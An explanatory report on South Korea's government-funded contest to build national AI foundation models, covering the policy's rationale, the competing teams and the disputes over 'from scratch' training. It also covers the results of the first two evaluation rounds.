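# South Korea's sovereign AI policy under Lee Jae-myung and the national foundation model project

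## Why the government wanted Korean models, and how it set up the contest (June to August 2025)

Since June 2025, President Lee Jae-myung's government has paid South Korean companies to build large AI models so that the country does not depend wholly on American or Chinese ones. The centre of the policy is the Independent AI Foundation Model Project ("Dokpamo" for short in Korean), a contest that the Ministry of Science and ICT began with five consortia. Three remain in December 2026, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom and the startup Upstage, and the ministry expects to choose two finalists in February 2027. It also plans a separate programme to build more capable models from March 2027, with 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) of state money (Lee Gyu-lee, *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*, 2026). Free public AI services that run on Korean models are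 due on 15 December (The Korea Herald, *AI services developed under gov't-led project to be launched on Dec. 15*, 2026).

### What a country can own of an AI model

A foundation model is a large AI model trained on broad data so that others can build many applications on it, from chatbots to tools that read medical records. Billions of numbers, called weights, determine what it does. They start out random. In training, the model predicts the next piece of a text, and the training program compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. Doing this over an enormous body of text takes large numbers of specialised processors (GPUs) and a lot of money.

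Going through the whole process is called training a model from scratch. It is much cheaper to take weights that somebody else has trained and adjust them with a smaller amount of new data. Developers can do this because some companies, such as Meta in the United States and DeepSeek in China, have published the weights of their models. Anyone with the hardware can run and adapt these open-weight models, within the terms of their licences.

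Sovereign AI here means AI that a country can build, run and change without permission from another country or a foreign company. People disagree about how much of it must be made at home, because building a model requires more than running or changing one. A Korean hospital can already run a foreign open-weight model on its own machines and change it, but building the next model takes data, processors and people who have built one before. Under the strictest definition, which requires the processors to be Korean too, no Korean team qualifies, because the processors come from the American company Nvidia.

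### Lee's promises and the reasons behind them

Lee opened his presidential campaign with AI. On 14 April 2025 he visited FuriosaAI, a Korean startup that designs AI chips, and spoke of 100 trillion won of investment in the field. He also promised a "Korean version of ChatGPT" that would be "freely accessible to all citizens", according to Daum's *AI takes center stage as candidates unveil plans*. He wanted Korea to become one of the world's top three AI powers and move from "a catching-up nation to a leading nation", as quoted in Platum's *South Korean Opposition Leader Pledges $75 Billion for AI Development*. Lee also expected free access to help industry, because mass use would produce data and the data would lead to new businesses.

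The top-three ambition predated Lee's candidacy. In April 2024, the previous government launched a council of officials and companies with the same aim, along with plans for large research projects and training, according to smartcity.go.kr's *Government launches 'AI Strategy Highest Level Council'* (2024).

The 100 trillion won always included private money as well as state spending. The ministry's June 2025 plan put the public share at a little over 16 trillion won over five years, including 12.3 trillion for the top-three goal, according to Asia Business Daily's *"AI Highway" to Be Built Nationwide*. In August the president unveiled a five-year agenda for all policy areas that would cost 210 trillion won, and in *Gov't AI initiative faces financing questions* (2025), The Korea Times asked where the money would come from. Lee later called the 2026 budget the country's "very first budget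 for opening the era of artificial intelligence" in a speech covered by Asia Business Daily's *Emphasizing Korea's First Budget to Usher in the AI Era*.

Behind the slogans are several separate arguments for a Korean model.

Officials most often cited dependence on foreign suppliers as the reason for wanting Korean models. When the call for applicants opened, Song Sang-hoon, a director-general at the ministry, described the project's purpose as "securing technological sovereignty in the AI era", according to AI Matters' *South Korea Launches Ambitious Project to Build Homegrown AI Model Rivaling ChatGPT*. *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model* (Park, 2026) reported that by July 2026, fear of losing access to foreign models had sped up work on a Korean one for defending critical infrastructure.

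The security argument overlaps with this one but adds a concern about secrecy. In February 2026 the ministry and the National AI Strategy Committee, which advises the president, published the government's AI action plan, *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026). It makes the ministry responsible for a Korean language model for cybersecurity, both to escape technical dependence on big foreign companies' general models and to keep sensitive information about threats from leaking abroad. The argument has some force because of North Korea. The Strategist's *Lee Jae-myung's AI aspirations for South Korea may be too ambitious* (2025) pointed to frequent cyberattacks by its state-backed groups, such as Lazarus.

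A third argument is that a model should suit the country that uses it. The action plan calls for a health-care model in addition to the project's general one, on the ground that medicine reflects each country's care system and culture. Choi Byung-ho, a professor at Korea University's AI institute, argued more broadly to Seo Hyo-bin (2026), in *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언*, that a sovereign model has to suit Korean factories, language, culture and security needs and be reasonably intelligent. The government also wanted models that Korean manufacturers and service companies could build on, and AI products to export. The Strategist noted that the telecom company KT and the internet company Naver were already developing language models for Thailand and Saudi Arabia.

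These arguments do not all support the same policy. Secrecy requires running the model on Korean machines, which is possible with a foreign open-weight model. Fit requires Korean data, which developers can add to a foreign model, at least up to a point. Only the first argument, in its long-run form, clearly supports training from scratch, because a country that wants to be sure of its next model needs people who can make one.

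### The officials in charge

Lee appointed people from the AI industry to two of the main posts. Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister, had led LG's AI research division. He was still in office in December 2026 and is also a deputy prime minister. Ha Jung-woo, the first senior presidential secretary for AI, had headed Naver's AI Innovation Centre, according to The Strategist. He attended the teams' first public presentation as presidential secretary, according to Asia Business Daily's *Motif And Trillion Labs Apply For Additional Call For 'National AI' Project*. Second vice minister Ryu Je-myung explains the project to the press, including in October 2026.

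LG and Naver both entered the contest and were among the five winners in August 2025. This is a potential conflict of interest, since Bae's ministry writes the rules and announces the results. The ministry later eliminated Naver's team in the first round, while LG's is still competing, but these outcomes do not settle whether the potential conflict mattered.

### From fifteen applicants to five

The ministry accepted applications from 20 June to 21 July 2025 and received 15, all from consortia. Asia Business Daily's *Fierce Competition Ignites for Sovereign AI Development* listed the consortium leaders, which ranged from the largest telecom companies to medical AI startups. Every consortium had to include university or graduate students, because the ministry also wanted to train researchers. *Korea picks 5 top teams to lead national AI development* (Choi Min-ji, 2025) described how a document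 review reduced the field to ten. The ten gave presentations at the end of July, and on 4 August the ministry named LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Naver Cloud, NC AI and Upstage as the winners.

Kakao, KT, Konan Technology, Motif Technologies and the science university KAIST lost at this last step, though KAIST also belongs to four of the five winning consortia. The ministry said it would design another project for the rejected teams, perhaps for specialised models.

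The judges scored technical ability and experience, the quality of the goals, the quality of the strategy and technology, and the expected impact, according to Asia Business Daily's *Naver, SKT, LG, NC, Upstage Selected as "National AI" Teams*. The models did not exist yet, so the judges were comparing track records and plans. *5 consortia selected to carry out Korea's national AI foundation model project*, in The Korea Times, quotes the ministry's praise for all five teams for "pursuing the essence of sovereign AI" by building from scratch. The ministry also credited open-source policies that let other companies use the models commercially, and plans to go beyond text to images, sound and video.

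The proposals differed widely. The table draws on both of those reports and on Asia Business Daily's *Five Leading Consortiums, Including Naver and LG, Selected*. A model's parameters are essentially its weights, so their number measures its size.

| Team | Background of the leader | Some of the partners | What it proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LG AI Research | LG group's research arm, developer of the Exaone models | LG Uplus, LG CNS, FuriosaAI, ESTsoft | A model with both general and expert abilities, for use across industries |
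| SK Telecom | Telecom company | Krafton (games), 42dot (mobility), Rebellions (chips) | AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user, for the public and for industry |
| Naver Cloud | Part of Naver, developer of HyperCLOVA X | US startup Twelve Labs, five universities | A single "omni" model for text, images, audio and video, and a marketplace for agents |
| NC AI | Spun off from the game company NCSoft in 2025 | The research institute ETRI, POSCO DX, Lotte Innovate | A model with 200 billion parameters, and models for particular industries |
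| Upstage | Startup, developer of the Solar models | Nota, Lablup, Flitto, Vuno | Models of 100 to 300 billion parameters, and more than 10 million users within three years |

### The target, the cuts and the money

Each team was to reach at least 95% of the performance of the leading models released anywhere in the previous six months. This benchmark moves as new models come out, so a team can fall behind even while its own model improves. Choi Kyoung-jin, who directs a centre for AI policy at Gachon University, made a similar point in October 2026, when he told Lee Gyu-lee that "today's frontier and next year's frontier are different".

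The 95% bar also means different things on different tests. Suppose the world's best model answers 98 questions out of 100 correctly. A Korean model that answers 94 correctly clears the bar but makes three times as many mistakes. On a harder test, where the best model scores only 40, a score of 38 is enough, and the two models are nearly equal. The choice of tests therefore matters a lot, and in August 2025 the ministry had not yet made it. It planned to settle the method of the first evaluation with the teams and to add contests involving experts and the public.

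The ministry planned to evaluate the models every six months, starting in December 2025, and drop one team each time until two were left in 2027. Meanwhile, the teams could call themselves "K-AI" companies.

The government supported the teams with data, recruitment and computing. The ministry set aside 10 billion won for datasets that all the teams would share and 20 billion for broadcast video, and gave each team 2.8 billion to prepare its own data. The June call had offered 3 to 5 billion a year for this. Only Upstage asked for help with recruitment, and the government agreed to pay the salaries and research costs of researchers the company hired from abroad. Upstage, NC AI and LG were to get either 512 of Nvidia's B200 GPUs or 1,024 of the older H100s. SK Telecom and Naver Cloud got none at first because they had won the separate tender to rent GPUs to the project, and so were supplying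 their competitors. They would become eligible in the second half of 2026.

Press reports put the government's support at about 200 billion won, including GPUs, research funding and data. Asia Business Daily reported before the selection that this was the allocation for 2025, so it does not cover the whole contest to 2027. The data items above add up to 44 billion won, a little over a fifth of the total, and most of the rest presumably went on computing. Later support could also be legal, since the action plan requires the ministry to draft a law under which such projects could train on copyrighted works, in keeping with the fair-use rule.

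### The case against building at all

Some of the first objections came from companies that build products on AI. Hwang Rigeon, a co-founder of the recruitment platform WantedLab, thought it more realistic to make services that solve users' problems and sell them worldwide than to compete over language models. Kim Juwon, chief executive of the analytics company Coxwave, told Asia Business Daily (*100 Trillion Won for AI Investment?*) that public resources should go into using the latest technology effectively. Both run businesses that would gain from a shift toward applications.

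At his confirmation hearing on 14 July 2025, Bae said the core of the project was to secure good domestic models and create an open environment in which startups, smaller companies and universities could use them. On this view, the models would be the basis for the applications that Hwang wanted. This is a reasonable reply, but a startup will pick a Korean model only if it works better or costs less to run than foreign models whose weights are free to download.

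Other critics doubted that Korea had the money, specialists and electricity for Lee's plan. The Strategist warned in July 2025 that the source of the promised 100 trillion won was unclear and that only three OECD countries were worse than Korea at keeping their AI specialists. Kwon Sung-dong, then floor leader of the conservative People Power Party, likened the plan to a good meal "without rice", because AI needs cheap and reliable electricity and he distrusted Lee's record on nuclear power. The government's action plan does at least instruct the climate ministry to include demand from data centres in the national power plan.

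The critics were largely right about the money, and the ministry has more or less conceded this. Ryu said in October 2026 that around 1,000 GPUs per team was hardly enough to keep pace with frontier models (those at or near the highest capability anywhere), and that competing on equal terms with the richest American companies was unrealistic. But he drew the opposite conclusion from the sceptics. Ahn Se-jun (2026), in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"*, quoted him as saying that the goal of an independent model had not changed and that investment had to move to an entirely different scale, hence the separate frontier programme. The independent lawmaker Han Dong-hoon was not persuaded by the explanation that foreign AI had advanced. He wrote that American and Chinese models were already advancing when the project began, and that Korea had lacked a strategy.

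The remaining objection is that adapting somebody else's model is cheaper. Kim's example was the American company Perplexity, which built its Sonar model on Meta's open-weight Llama and became a rival to Google without training a foundation model from scratch. Bae's later defence of the project does not really answer this. In a September 2026 post quoted in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026), he wrote that "not all AI needed in industries has to be a massive frontier model" and that companies need AI that suits their field in cost, speed and security. But a company can often get that by adapting an open-weight model.

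The better reply is that Meta or DeepSeek could stop publishing such models, or publish new ones on worse terms. They cannot take back weights that a Korean company has already downloaded, so a sudden cut-off is a much smaller danger than with a model that runs only on its owner's servers. But without new releases on acceptable terms, a country where nobody has trained a large model would be left with an ageing copy and no quick way to replace it. If that is the risk the government is paying to reduce, the engineers and students who learn to train a model in the contest may be worth more than the model they produce, and a score relative to the best current foreign system is a poor measure of what the money has bought.

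## The first round and the dispute over what counts as a Korean model (August 2025 to early 2026)

The five teams showed their first models in Seoul on 30 December 2025, less than five months after the ministry had chosen them. The ministry had planned to drop one team after this round, but on 15 January 2026 it dropped two, NC AI and Naver Cloud. It dropped Naver because its entry contained weights that other developers had trained. The policy had not settled how much of a model a Korean team had to make itself, and this question became central to the round.

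### What the teams had built

LG, SK Telecom and Upstage had each trained a large language model with a mixture-of-experts architecture. Naver had trained two much smaller models that handle images as well as text, one of which also handles sound. NC AI, which had proposed a model with 200 billion parameters, entered a model called VAETKI. The figures below come from LG AI Research's *K-EXAONE Technical Report*, SK Telecom's *A.X K1 Technical Report*, Upstage's *Solar Open Technical Report*, and NAVER Cloud's *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* and *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (all 2026).

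| Team | Model | Parameters | Active for each token | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | A.X K1 | 519 billion | 33 billion | About 10 trillion tokens |
| LG AI Research | K-EXAONE | 236 billion | 23 billion | 11 trillion tokens |
| Upstage | Solar Open | 102 billion | 12 billion | About 20 trillion tokens |
| Naver Cloud | HyperCLOVA X 32B Think | 32 billion | All | Over 6 trillion tokens |
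| Naver Cloud | HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni | 8 billion | All | Text, then about 2.6 trillion tokens of text, images and audio |

Tokens are words or pieces of words. Inside the model, each token becomes a list of numbers that passes through a stack of layers, 61 of them in A.X K1. In an ordinary model, each layer sends every token through the same large network. A mixture-of-experts layer has many smaller networks side by side instead, known as experts. A.X K1 has 192 of them, and a small extra network, the router, computes a score for each. The program then runs only the eight experts with the highest scores, plus one shared expert that it runs for every token, and adds up the results:

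$$y = S(x) + \sum_{i \in T(x)} g_i(x)\,E_i(x)$$

Here $x$ is the token's list of numbers, $S$ is the shared expert, $T(x)$ is the set of eight chosen experts, $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$, and $g_i(x)$ is the weight that output gets from the router's score. Each token therefore uses 33 billion of A.X K1's 519 billion parameters, or about 6%. The model can hold as much knowledge as a very large model while needing roughly the computation of one with 33 billion parameters. All 519 billion parameters still have to be loaded into memory, which takes about half a terabyte even at one byte each.

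The experts and the router start out random and develop together during training, without anyone assigning subjects to the experts. If the router sends too much text to a few experts early on, the others get too little to learn much. Upstage tried one published remedy on a small prototype, found the early layers still badly unbalanced, and added a penalty for uneven use, the sort of thing Korean engineers learn only by training models.

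A model's total size is a poor guide to how much training it has had. A common rule of thumb estimates training computation at six operations per active parameter per token. This gives 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations for K-EXAONE, which matches LG's own figure, about 2.0 × 10²⁴ for A.X K1, and 1.4 × 10²⁴ for Solar Open. By this estimate, A.X K1 took less than one and a half times as much computation as Solar Open, though it is five times as large. Computer Weekly reported that SK Telecom had planned to train for about 75 days on 1,024 Nvidia H200 GPUs, which it procured itself.

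Naver instead started with a small model. NAVER (2026) explained that it could test architectures and data mixtures more cheaply at this size and scale up later.

K-EXAONE came close to the best open-weight models of the time. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, LG AI Research measured 83.8 for K-EXAONE and 85.0 for DeepSeek-V3.2. On KoBALT, a test of Korean, K-EXAONE scored 61.8 and DeepSeek's model 62.1, which weakens the argument that Korea needs its own model to suit its language.

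### The accusation against Upstage

On 1 January 2026, Ko Seok-hyun, chief executive of the Korean startup Sionic AI, publicly claimed that Solar Open was derived from GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model by the Chinese company Zhipu AI. He called it "highly regrettable" that a suspected copy had entered a taxpayer-funded project, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage Firmly Denies Chinese Model Plagiarism Allegations*. His main evidence was that the two models' LayerNorm weights, which rescale the numbers inside a model to keep training stable, were 96.8% similar in some parts, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*.

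Upstage answered the next day. Its chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, invited about 70 people from industry and government, streamed the meeting on YouTube, and disclosed training logs and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. According to Digital Today, he said that LayerNorm made up about 0.0004% of the model and that unrelated models normally had high similarity there. He also said that Solar Open's vocabulary of word pieces shared only 41% of its entries with the other model's, whereas models of the same family usually share over 70%. Upstage had reused some public code for running the model, he said, as the licence allowed, and had since corrected the attribution.

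Kim went too far in concluding that the other 99.9996% of Solar Open was completely different, because the LayerNorm weights' small share of the model is not evidence about the rest. The logs and checkpoints were better evidence, because training a model from random weights leaves a record of large errors that shrink over months, while lightly adjusting a copy does not.

On 3 January Ko apologised for going public before checking further. Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon wrote that he had seen "a bright future for Korean AI" in the debate.

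Sionic then worked out what had gone wrong, in Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*. Ko had used cosine similarity, which treats each list of weights as an arrow and measures the angle between two arrows:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{|a|\,|b|}$$

LayerNorm weights usually start at 1 and stay mostly positive, so the weight vectors of any two models point in roughly the same direction. For example, the lists (0.4, 0.5, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.5, 0.4) have a cosine similarity of 0.95, even though one rises where the other falls. The Pearson correlation uses the same formula after subtracting each list's average, which removes the shared direction and leaves how the values vary within each list. For these lists it is −1.

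Sionic AI found an average cosine similarity of 0.95 between Solar Open and GLM-4.5-Air, but a Pearson correlation of about 0.01. Comparing each model with Microsoft's unrelated Phi-3.5-MoE gave similar results. INTELLECT-3, a further-trained version of GLM-4.5-Air, scored about 1.0 on both measures when compared with the original.

A Pearson correlation near 1 over thousands of weights is strong evidence of copying, because two models that start from different random numbers would not be expected to end up with the same pattern. A correlation near zero is weaker evidence of independence. Sionic had compared about 190,000 of Solar Open's 102 billion weights, and it recommended more thorough methods before drawing a firm conclusion.

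Comparing weights also does not show what a model has learned from other models' output. The Korean teams trained their own weights, but partly on text generated by other developers' models. Upstage used open models to produce 4.5 trillion tokens of synthetic training data, over a fifth of the total, and SK Telecom also used open-source models to generate synthetic text.

### Architecture, code and weights

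Kim's defence distinguished a model's architecture and inference code from its weights, a distinction the ministry later adopted in substance. An architecture specifies the number and width of a model's layers and how its experts work. Developers publish architectures, but a model built from one can do nothing useful until someone trains it. Inference code runs the trained model. The architecture and inference code cost little compared with the weights, which only training produces.

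By this standard all three large models were Korean, though none had a wholly original design. Upstage wrote that it had kept close to OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Zhipu's GLM-4.5, and used eight of 128 experts plus a shared one. LG chose the same numbers of experts. SK Telecom took its method of attention (the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones) from DeepSeek, which it credited.

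Critics faulted both Upstage and SK Telecom for how they acknowledged their references. The ministry's experts treated this as an ethical shortcoming that did not affect whether a team passed, according to the briefing translated in Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project* (2026).

### Naver's borrowed encoder

Naver admitted the claim against it, which concerned model weights. A model that works with pictures needs an encoder, which turns an image into numbers that the language model can process alongside text. In early January, analysts compared the vision encoder in HyperCLOVA X 32B Think with the one in Qwen, an open-weight model by the Chinese company Alibaba. *Naver Admits Use of Chinese AI Technology in Korea's Sovereign AI Model* (Lee Seung-won, 2026) put the cosine similarity at 99.51%. Cosine similarity alone can mislead, as the Upstage affair had just shown, but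 *Controversy Over 'From Scratch' Standards for Proprietary AI Models*, in The Asia Business Daily, reported that the Pearson correlation was high too.

Naver told the newspaper on 7 January that it had chosen a standard, high-performing encoder to make the model more stable, that it had its own vision technology, and that it could replace the encoder later. It compared the language model to a brain and the encoder to an optic nerve. Critics replied that the encoder also picks out which parts of an image matter, so it does some of the brain's work. Industry sources said the encoder made up about 12% of the parameters in operation. Naver later told the ministry that the share was low.

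### The result of 15 January

The ministry scored the models out of 100. Benchmarks counted for 40 points, a review by ten outside specialists for 35, and a trial by 49 users experienced in AI, including startup founders, for 25. The specialists read the teams' technical reports and training logs. The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* gives LG's results and the averages across all five teams. The benchmark average can be calculated from the other averages.

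| Part of the evaluation | Maximum | LG AI Research | Average of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 40 | 33.6 | 30.4 |
| Specialists | 35 | 31.6 | 28.5 |
| Users | 25 | 25.0 | 20.8 |
| Total | 100 | 90.2 | 79.7 |

LG's benchmark points came from three sets of tests. It scored 9.2 out of 10 on tests from a state agency, level with SK Telecom, and 14.4 out of 20 on 13 widely used international tests. LG and Upstage both earned a perfect 10 on tests against target models, but each company had set its own targets, so the perfect scores mean less than the 14.4. Second vice minister Ryu Je-myung said that some teams had matched or beaten their targets, but acknowledged a gap with the world's best models.

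The ministry did not publish the other teams' total scores, to avoid harming the companies. NC AI was presumably eliminated because of its score. The ministry disqualified Naver for a different reason, ruling that its model was not independent.

Ryu's officials had judged independence on three criteria. Technically, a team had to train the whole model from scratch, with its own architecture, data and training process, though it could use open-source tools. As a matter of policy, no outside licence could limit the team's control. Ethically, the team had to be open about its sources and comply with their licences. Naver failed the technical test because its video and audio encoders did not start from newly initialised weights.

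At the briefing Ryu also stressed that Naver had used the weights "as-is", in a frozen state, meaning that training never changed them. Naver's published reports only partly support this. In the 8B model, NAVER Cloud froze the audio encoder, which derives from OpenAI's Whisper, and a ready-made tool that turns images into tokens. But it describes the vision encoder in both models as unfrozen, so that it could learn Korean landmarks and dense Korean script. The 99.51% similarity is compatible with that, since further training can change weights very little. INTELLECT-3's developers also changed some of its LayerNorm weights, and the correlation with its parent model stayed near 1.

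If the fault was freezing the encoder's weights, a team could comply by borrowing an encoder and training it further, but not if every part has to start from random weights. Ryu's remarks supported both readings, although he also said that a team using an open model should have reset its weights completely, which favours the stricter one.

### Control or experience

Naver had the better argument about control. The encoder was open-source, and a licence change by Alibaba, one objection raised in the press, would not normally affect the copy Naver already held. Naver was also right that it could build a replacement. In June 2026 it announced its own vision encoder, HyperCLOVA X CLIP, in *Seeing and hearing the field for ourselves* (2026).

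Ryu said that the ministry encouraged the use of open source, but that teams should train models themselves "rather than free-riding on someone else's training experience". This fits the aim of having people in Korea who can build the next model, since a team that borrows an encoder has not shown that it can train one.

But the other teams had not shown it either. Naver was the only one to present a model for text, images and sound together, and SK Telecom planned to add abilities beyond text in the second round. Naver had trained its language model itself before adding images and sound, while its rivals could pass without any encoder. In August 2025 the ministry had praised the teams for planning to go beyond text, but its rule now made that riskier, at least for a team short of time.

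### Was the rule clear?

The call for applicants had required a model developed in Korea "from design to pre-training", with no licensing issues over other companies' models. On a plain reading, this covers the encoder, which is part of the model. Choi Byung-ho of Korea University thought Naver's entry was unlikely to qualify if the ministry applied the call strictly. He blamed the company's strategy rather than its technical ability.

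When the dispute broke out, a ministry official told The Asia Business Daily that the ministry had set no specific criteria for "from scratch", that no global standard existed, and that experts and industry should work one out. About a week later, the ministry disqualified Naver under the requirement for using a borrowed encoder. It also promised a more specific standard for the second round, with points based on how much of the training a team has done itself.

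Ryu noted that Naver had never asked about encoders in advance, though it could have. The ministry's handling of Naver's defence is harder to justify. The ministry disregarded the company's explanation because it arrived after the evaluation had finished. Yet Naver had made its main points in the press on 7 January, and the ministry had announced that the evaluation would run from 5 to 15 January. The official quoted that week had said the evaluation would take the controversy into account.

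The wording was enough to warn Naver that using a foreign encoder was risky, but not that it would lead to disqualification. Naver accepted the decision and did not appeal within the ten days allowed.

### The call for a fourth team

With three teams left instead of four, the ministry announced another call. It was open to new consortia and to everyone who had applied in 2025, including the two teams the ministry had just eliminated. The winner would get the same project time, GPUs and data as the others, and the ministry was willing to delay the next evaluation by about a month to make up for the late start. It denied favouring anyone, and said that if no teams were willing to apply, it might give the resources to the remaining three.

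The best-known candidates did not try again. Financial News' *Backlash after 'Team Korea AI' loses in first round* (2026) reports that by 18 January Naver Cloud, NC AI and Kakao had all said they were not considering it. Many in the industry thought the benefits of another attempt were small compared with the risks, including that of a second public loss.

Two startups applied, Motif Technologies and Trillion Labs, compared with 15 consortia in the original call. The ministry chose Motif, which had reached the last ten in 2025 and lost. Motif had already built a small foundation model with 2.6 billion parameters, about a two-hundredth of the size of A.X K1. Its *Motif 2.6B Technical Report* (2025) describes experiments with less common designs for the model's attention and other components.

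## The second round, in which the team with the best benchmark score was cut (February to September 2026)

Motif Technologies, the startup that took the vacant place in February 2026, had the most capable model of the four teams by August, according to an international index. The ministry eliminated Motif on 18 August. LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage advanced with lower index scores but better marks from experts and users. The argument that followed was about how much a model's measured ability should count compared with signs that people will use it.

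### The four models

SK Telecom and LG had made their models bigger. A.X K2 has 688 billion parameters, about a third more than A.X K1. Lim Woo-hyung, co-head of LG AI Research, said a company that wants to compete with the frontier cannot avoid building a much larger model, and conceded that K-EXAONE 2.0's progress since the first round might look modest (Ahn Se-jun and Seo Hyo-bin, 2026, *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지*). Upstage kept Solar Open2 smaller and compared it with open models of under 320 billion parameters.

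Motif had about 30 people and about 700 GPUs, and built Motif 3 in roughly five months, according to Ahn Kwang-seob (2026) in *독파모 2차평가 눈앞...무엇을 '평가' 해야 하나*. Ahn, an adjunct professor at Sejong University, read the technical reports on all four models before the result came out.

### Where they stood in the world

The ministry commissioned Artificial Analysis, a San Francisco company, to test the models. Its Intelligence Index combines nine tests, which the company runs itself instead of relying on developers' figures. Agent tasks make up 34% of the score, coding and scientific reasoning 24% each, and general abilities 18%. In one agent test, models do work from 44 occupations, and in another they use software tools to complete banking tasks.

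The table combines the Korean results of 13 August, from Seo Hyo-bin's *독파모 글로벌 AI 벤치마크 평가 '이변'* (2026), with the foreign scores Ahn Kwang-seob gave three days earlier.

| Model | Developer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (highest of all) | Anthropic, United States | 60.7 |
| GLM-5.2 (highest open-weight model) | Zhipu AI, China | 51.1 |
| **Motif 3** | Motif Technologies | 47 |
| MiniMax M3 | MiniMax, China | 44.4 |
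| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek, China | 44.3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot AI, China | 44.2 |
| **Solar Open2** | Upstage | 37 |
| **A.X K2** | SK Telecom | 35 |
| **K-EXAONE 2.0** | LG AI Research | 31 |

The ministry said Motif 3 ranked tenth in the world and was the best model from outside the United States and China. LG, which had won the first round, came last of the four.

On this index, no team came near the project's original target of 95% of the best models' performance. Motif 3 had 77% of Claude Opus 5's score and K-EXAONE 2.0 had 51%. Even against the best open-weight model, Motif 3 reached only 92%.

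The technical reports could easily give a better impression. Ahn Kwang-seob noticed that SK Telecom, LG and Upstage had compared their models mostly with Chinese open-weight models, and had left out both GLM-5.2 and the best American models. Upstage reported beating closed models in Korean, but only the cheaper ones, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Ahn thought such comparisons were fair in a technical document, since the models were similar in size or cost. They become misleading when the press presents them as a victory over OpenAI and Anthropic.

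He also checked how reliable the measurements were. The companies had separately tested some of the same foreign models, and their results agreed to within about a point, except for GLM-5.1's score on a hard reasoning test. LG had copied the developer's official score of 31.0, while SK Telecom measured 28.0. One discrepancy is limited evidence, but the close agreement elsewhere is a good reason to take independently measured scores seriously.

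The models did best in mathematics and Korean. On CLIcK, a test of Korean language and culture, A.X K2 scored 91.6 and GLM-5.1 about 89. On a test of finding information on the web, A.X K2 scored 9.3 and GLM-5.1 scored 29.1. Ahn worried that companies pay for AI that finishes work for them, and most of the Korean models were weak at this.

### How the ministry marked them

The ministry kept the first round's split of 40 points for benchmarks, 35 for experts and 25 for users, but changed what went into each part. The index now supplied 25 of the benchmark points, and tests by the National Information Society Agency, a state body, supplied the other 15. Those tests covered seven areas, including mathematics, safety and Korean. The ministry dropped the tests against targets that each company had set for itself.

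Ten outside experts could award up to 10 points for strategy and technology, 10 for results and plans, and 15 for the model's expected impact and contribution, up from 10 in the first round. They also checked that each model met the minimum standard of independence.

In the user trial, scores from 49 heads of AI startups counted for 15 points and, for the first time, scores from ordinary citizens counted for 10. About 1,400 people applied for the citizens' panel. The ministry drew 200 at random, with quotas for age and sex, and 185 took part after checks for conflicts of interest (Ahn Se-jun, 2026, *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억*; Seo Hyo-bin, 2026, *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개*).

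At first the ministry published only averages and the gaps between first and fourth place. The averages were 22.5 points for benchmarks, 28.8 for experts and 17.6 for users, and the gaps were 4.0, 2.4 and 5.0 points respectively. The ministry released the total scores on 27 August, after Motif objected. The table uses these totals and the scores for individual items reported by Lee Seung-hyun, an adjunct professor at Gachon University, and Kim Dong-won of ZDNet Korea. LG's benchmark score and the figures marked "about" are calculated from the others.

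| Team | Benchmarks (40) | Experts (35) | Users (25) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | about 22 | about 29 | 19.1 | 70.6 |
| Upstage | about 23 | about 29 | 18.1 | 69.9 |
| LG AI Research | 20.6 | 29.5 | 18.9 | 69.0 |
| Motif | 24.6 | 27.1 | 14.1 | 65.8 |

### What cost Motif its place

Motif's exact index score was 47.4, and it received 11.9 of the 25 points. This is what a simple proportion gives:

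$$25 \times \frac{47.4}{100} \approx 11.9$$

On this scale, Motif's ten-point lead over Upstage counted for 2.5 points and its 16-point lead over LG for 4. Experts scored Motif 2.4 points below LG and users scored it 4.8 below, which more than cancelled its 4-point lead over LG.

According to Lee Gyu-lee (2026), in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*, vice minister Ryu credited Motif with "outstanding technological capabilities" but said it had done somewhat worse on usability and applicability. He also said that no single item had been decisive, but the scores published later suggest that the user score was. If Motif had received its three rivals' average user score of 18.7, its total would have been 70.4 and it would have finished second. With their average expert score instead, it would still have finished last. The citizens' panel was not decisive, as Ryu said, because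 Motif would have finished last even without it.

Some of what the ministry counted as usability reflected the companies more than their models. It praised SK Telecom for large commercial deployments, and Upstage for its links with the web portal Daum and the chip designer FuriosaAI. Motif, a company of 30 people, could hardly have matched this in five months. But the ministry had a case against Motif on usability. LG and SK Telecom had released their new models under a licence that allows commercial use, whereas the test version of Motif 3 available in early August was for research and non-commercial use, so Korean companies could not have built products on it.

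The user trial had a more obvious flaw, because the testers knew which company had made each model. The ministry justified this by saying that people can often work out a model's identity by asking it questions, but that is a poor reason to tell everybody at the start. Nobody has established how much the names affected the scores. Upstage, a startup like Motif, finished only one point behind SK Telecom, so a general preference for big companies is unlikely to explain all of Motif's deficit.

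### Had Motif trained for the test?

Before the result, competitors suspected that one of the models had been tuned to the benchmarks. AfterQuery, an American company that sells training data and methods for improving models' weak areas, had approached teams in the project around the time of a machine-learning conference in Korea in July. It later wrote on LinkedIn that it had been Motif 3's "sole data partner" and advertised the model's results on several tests, two of which are part of the current index.

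Motif's chief executive, Lim Jung-hwan, told Seo Hyo-bin that AfterQuery sold data on many kinds of agent tasks. He argued that a generally useful model has to be able to do such tasks, and that if training on them makes it better, its score will naturally rise.

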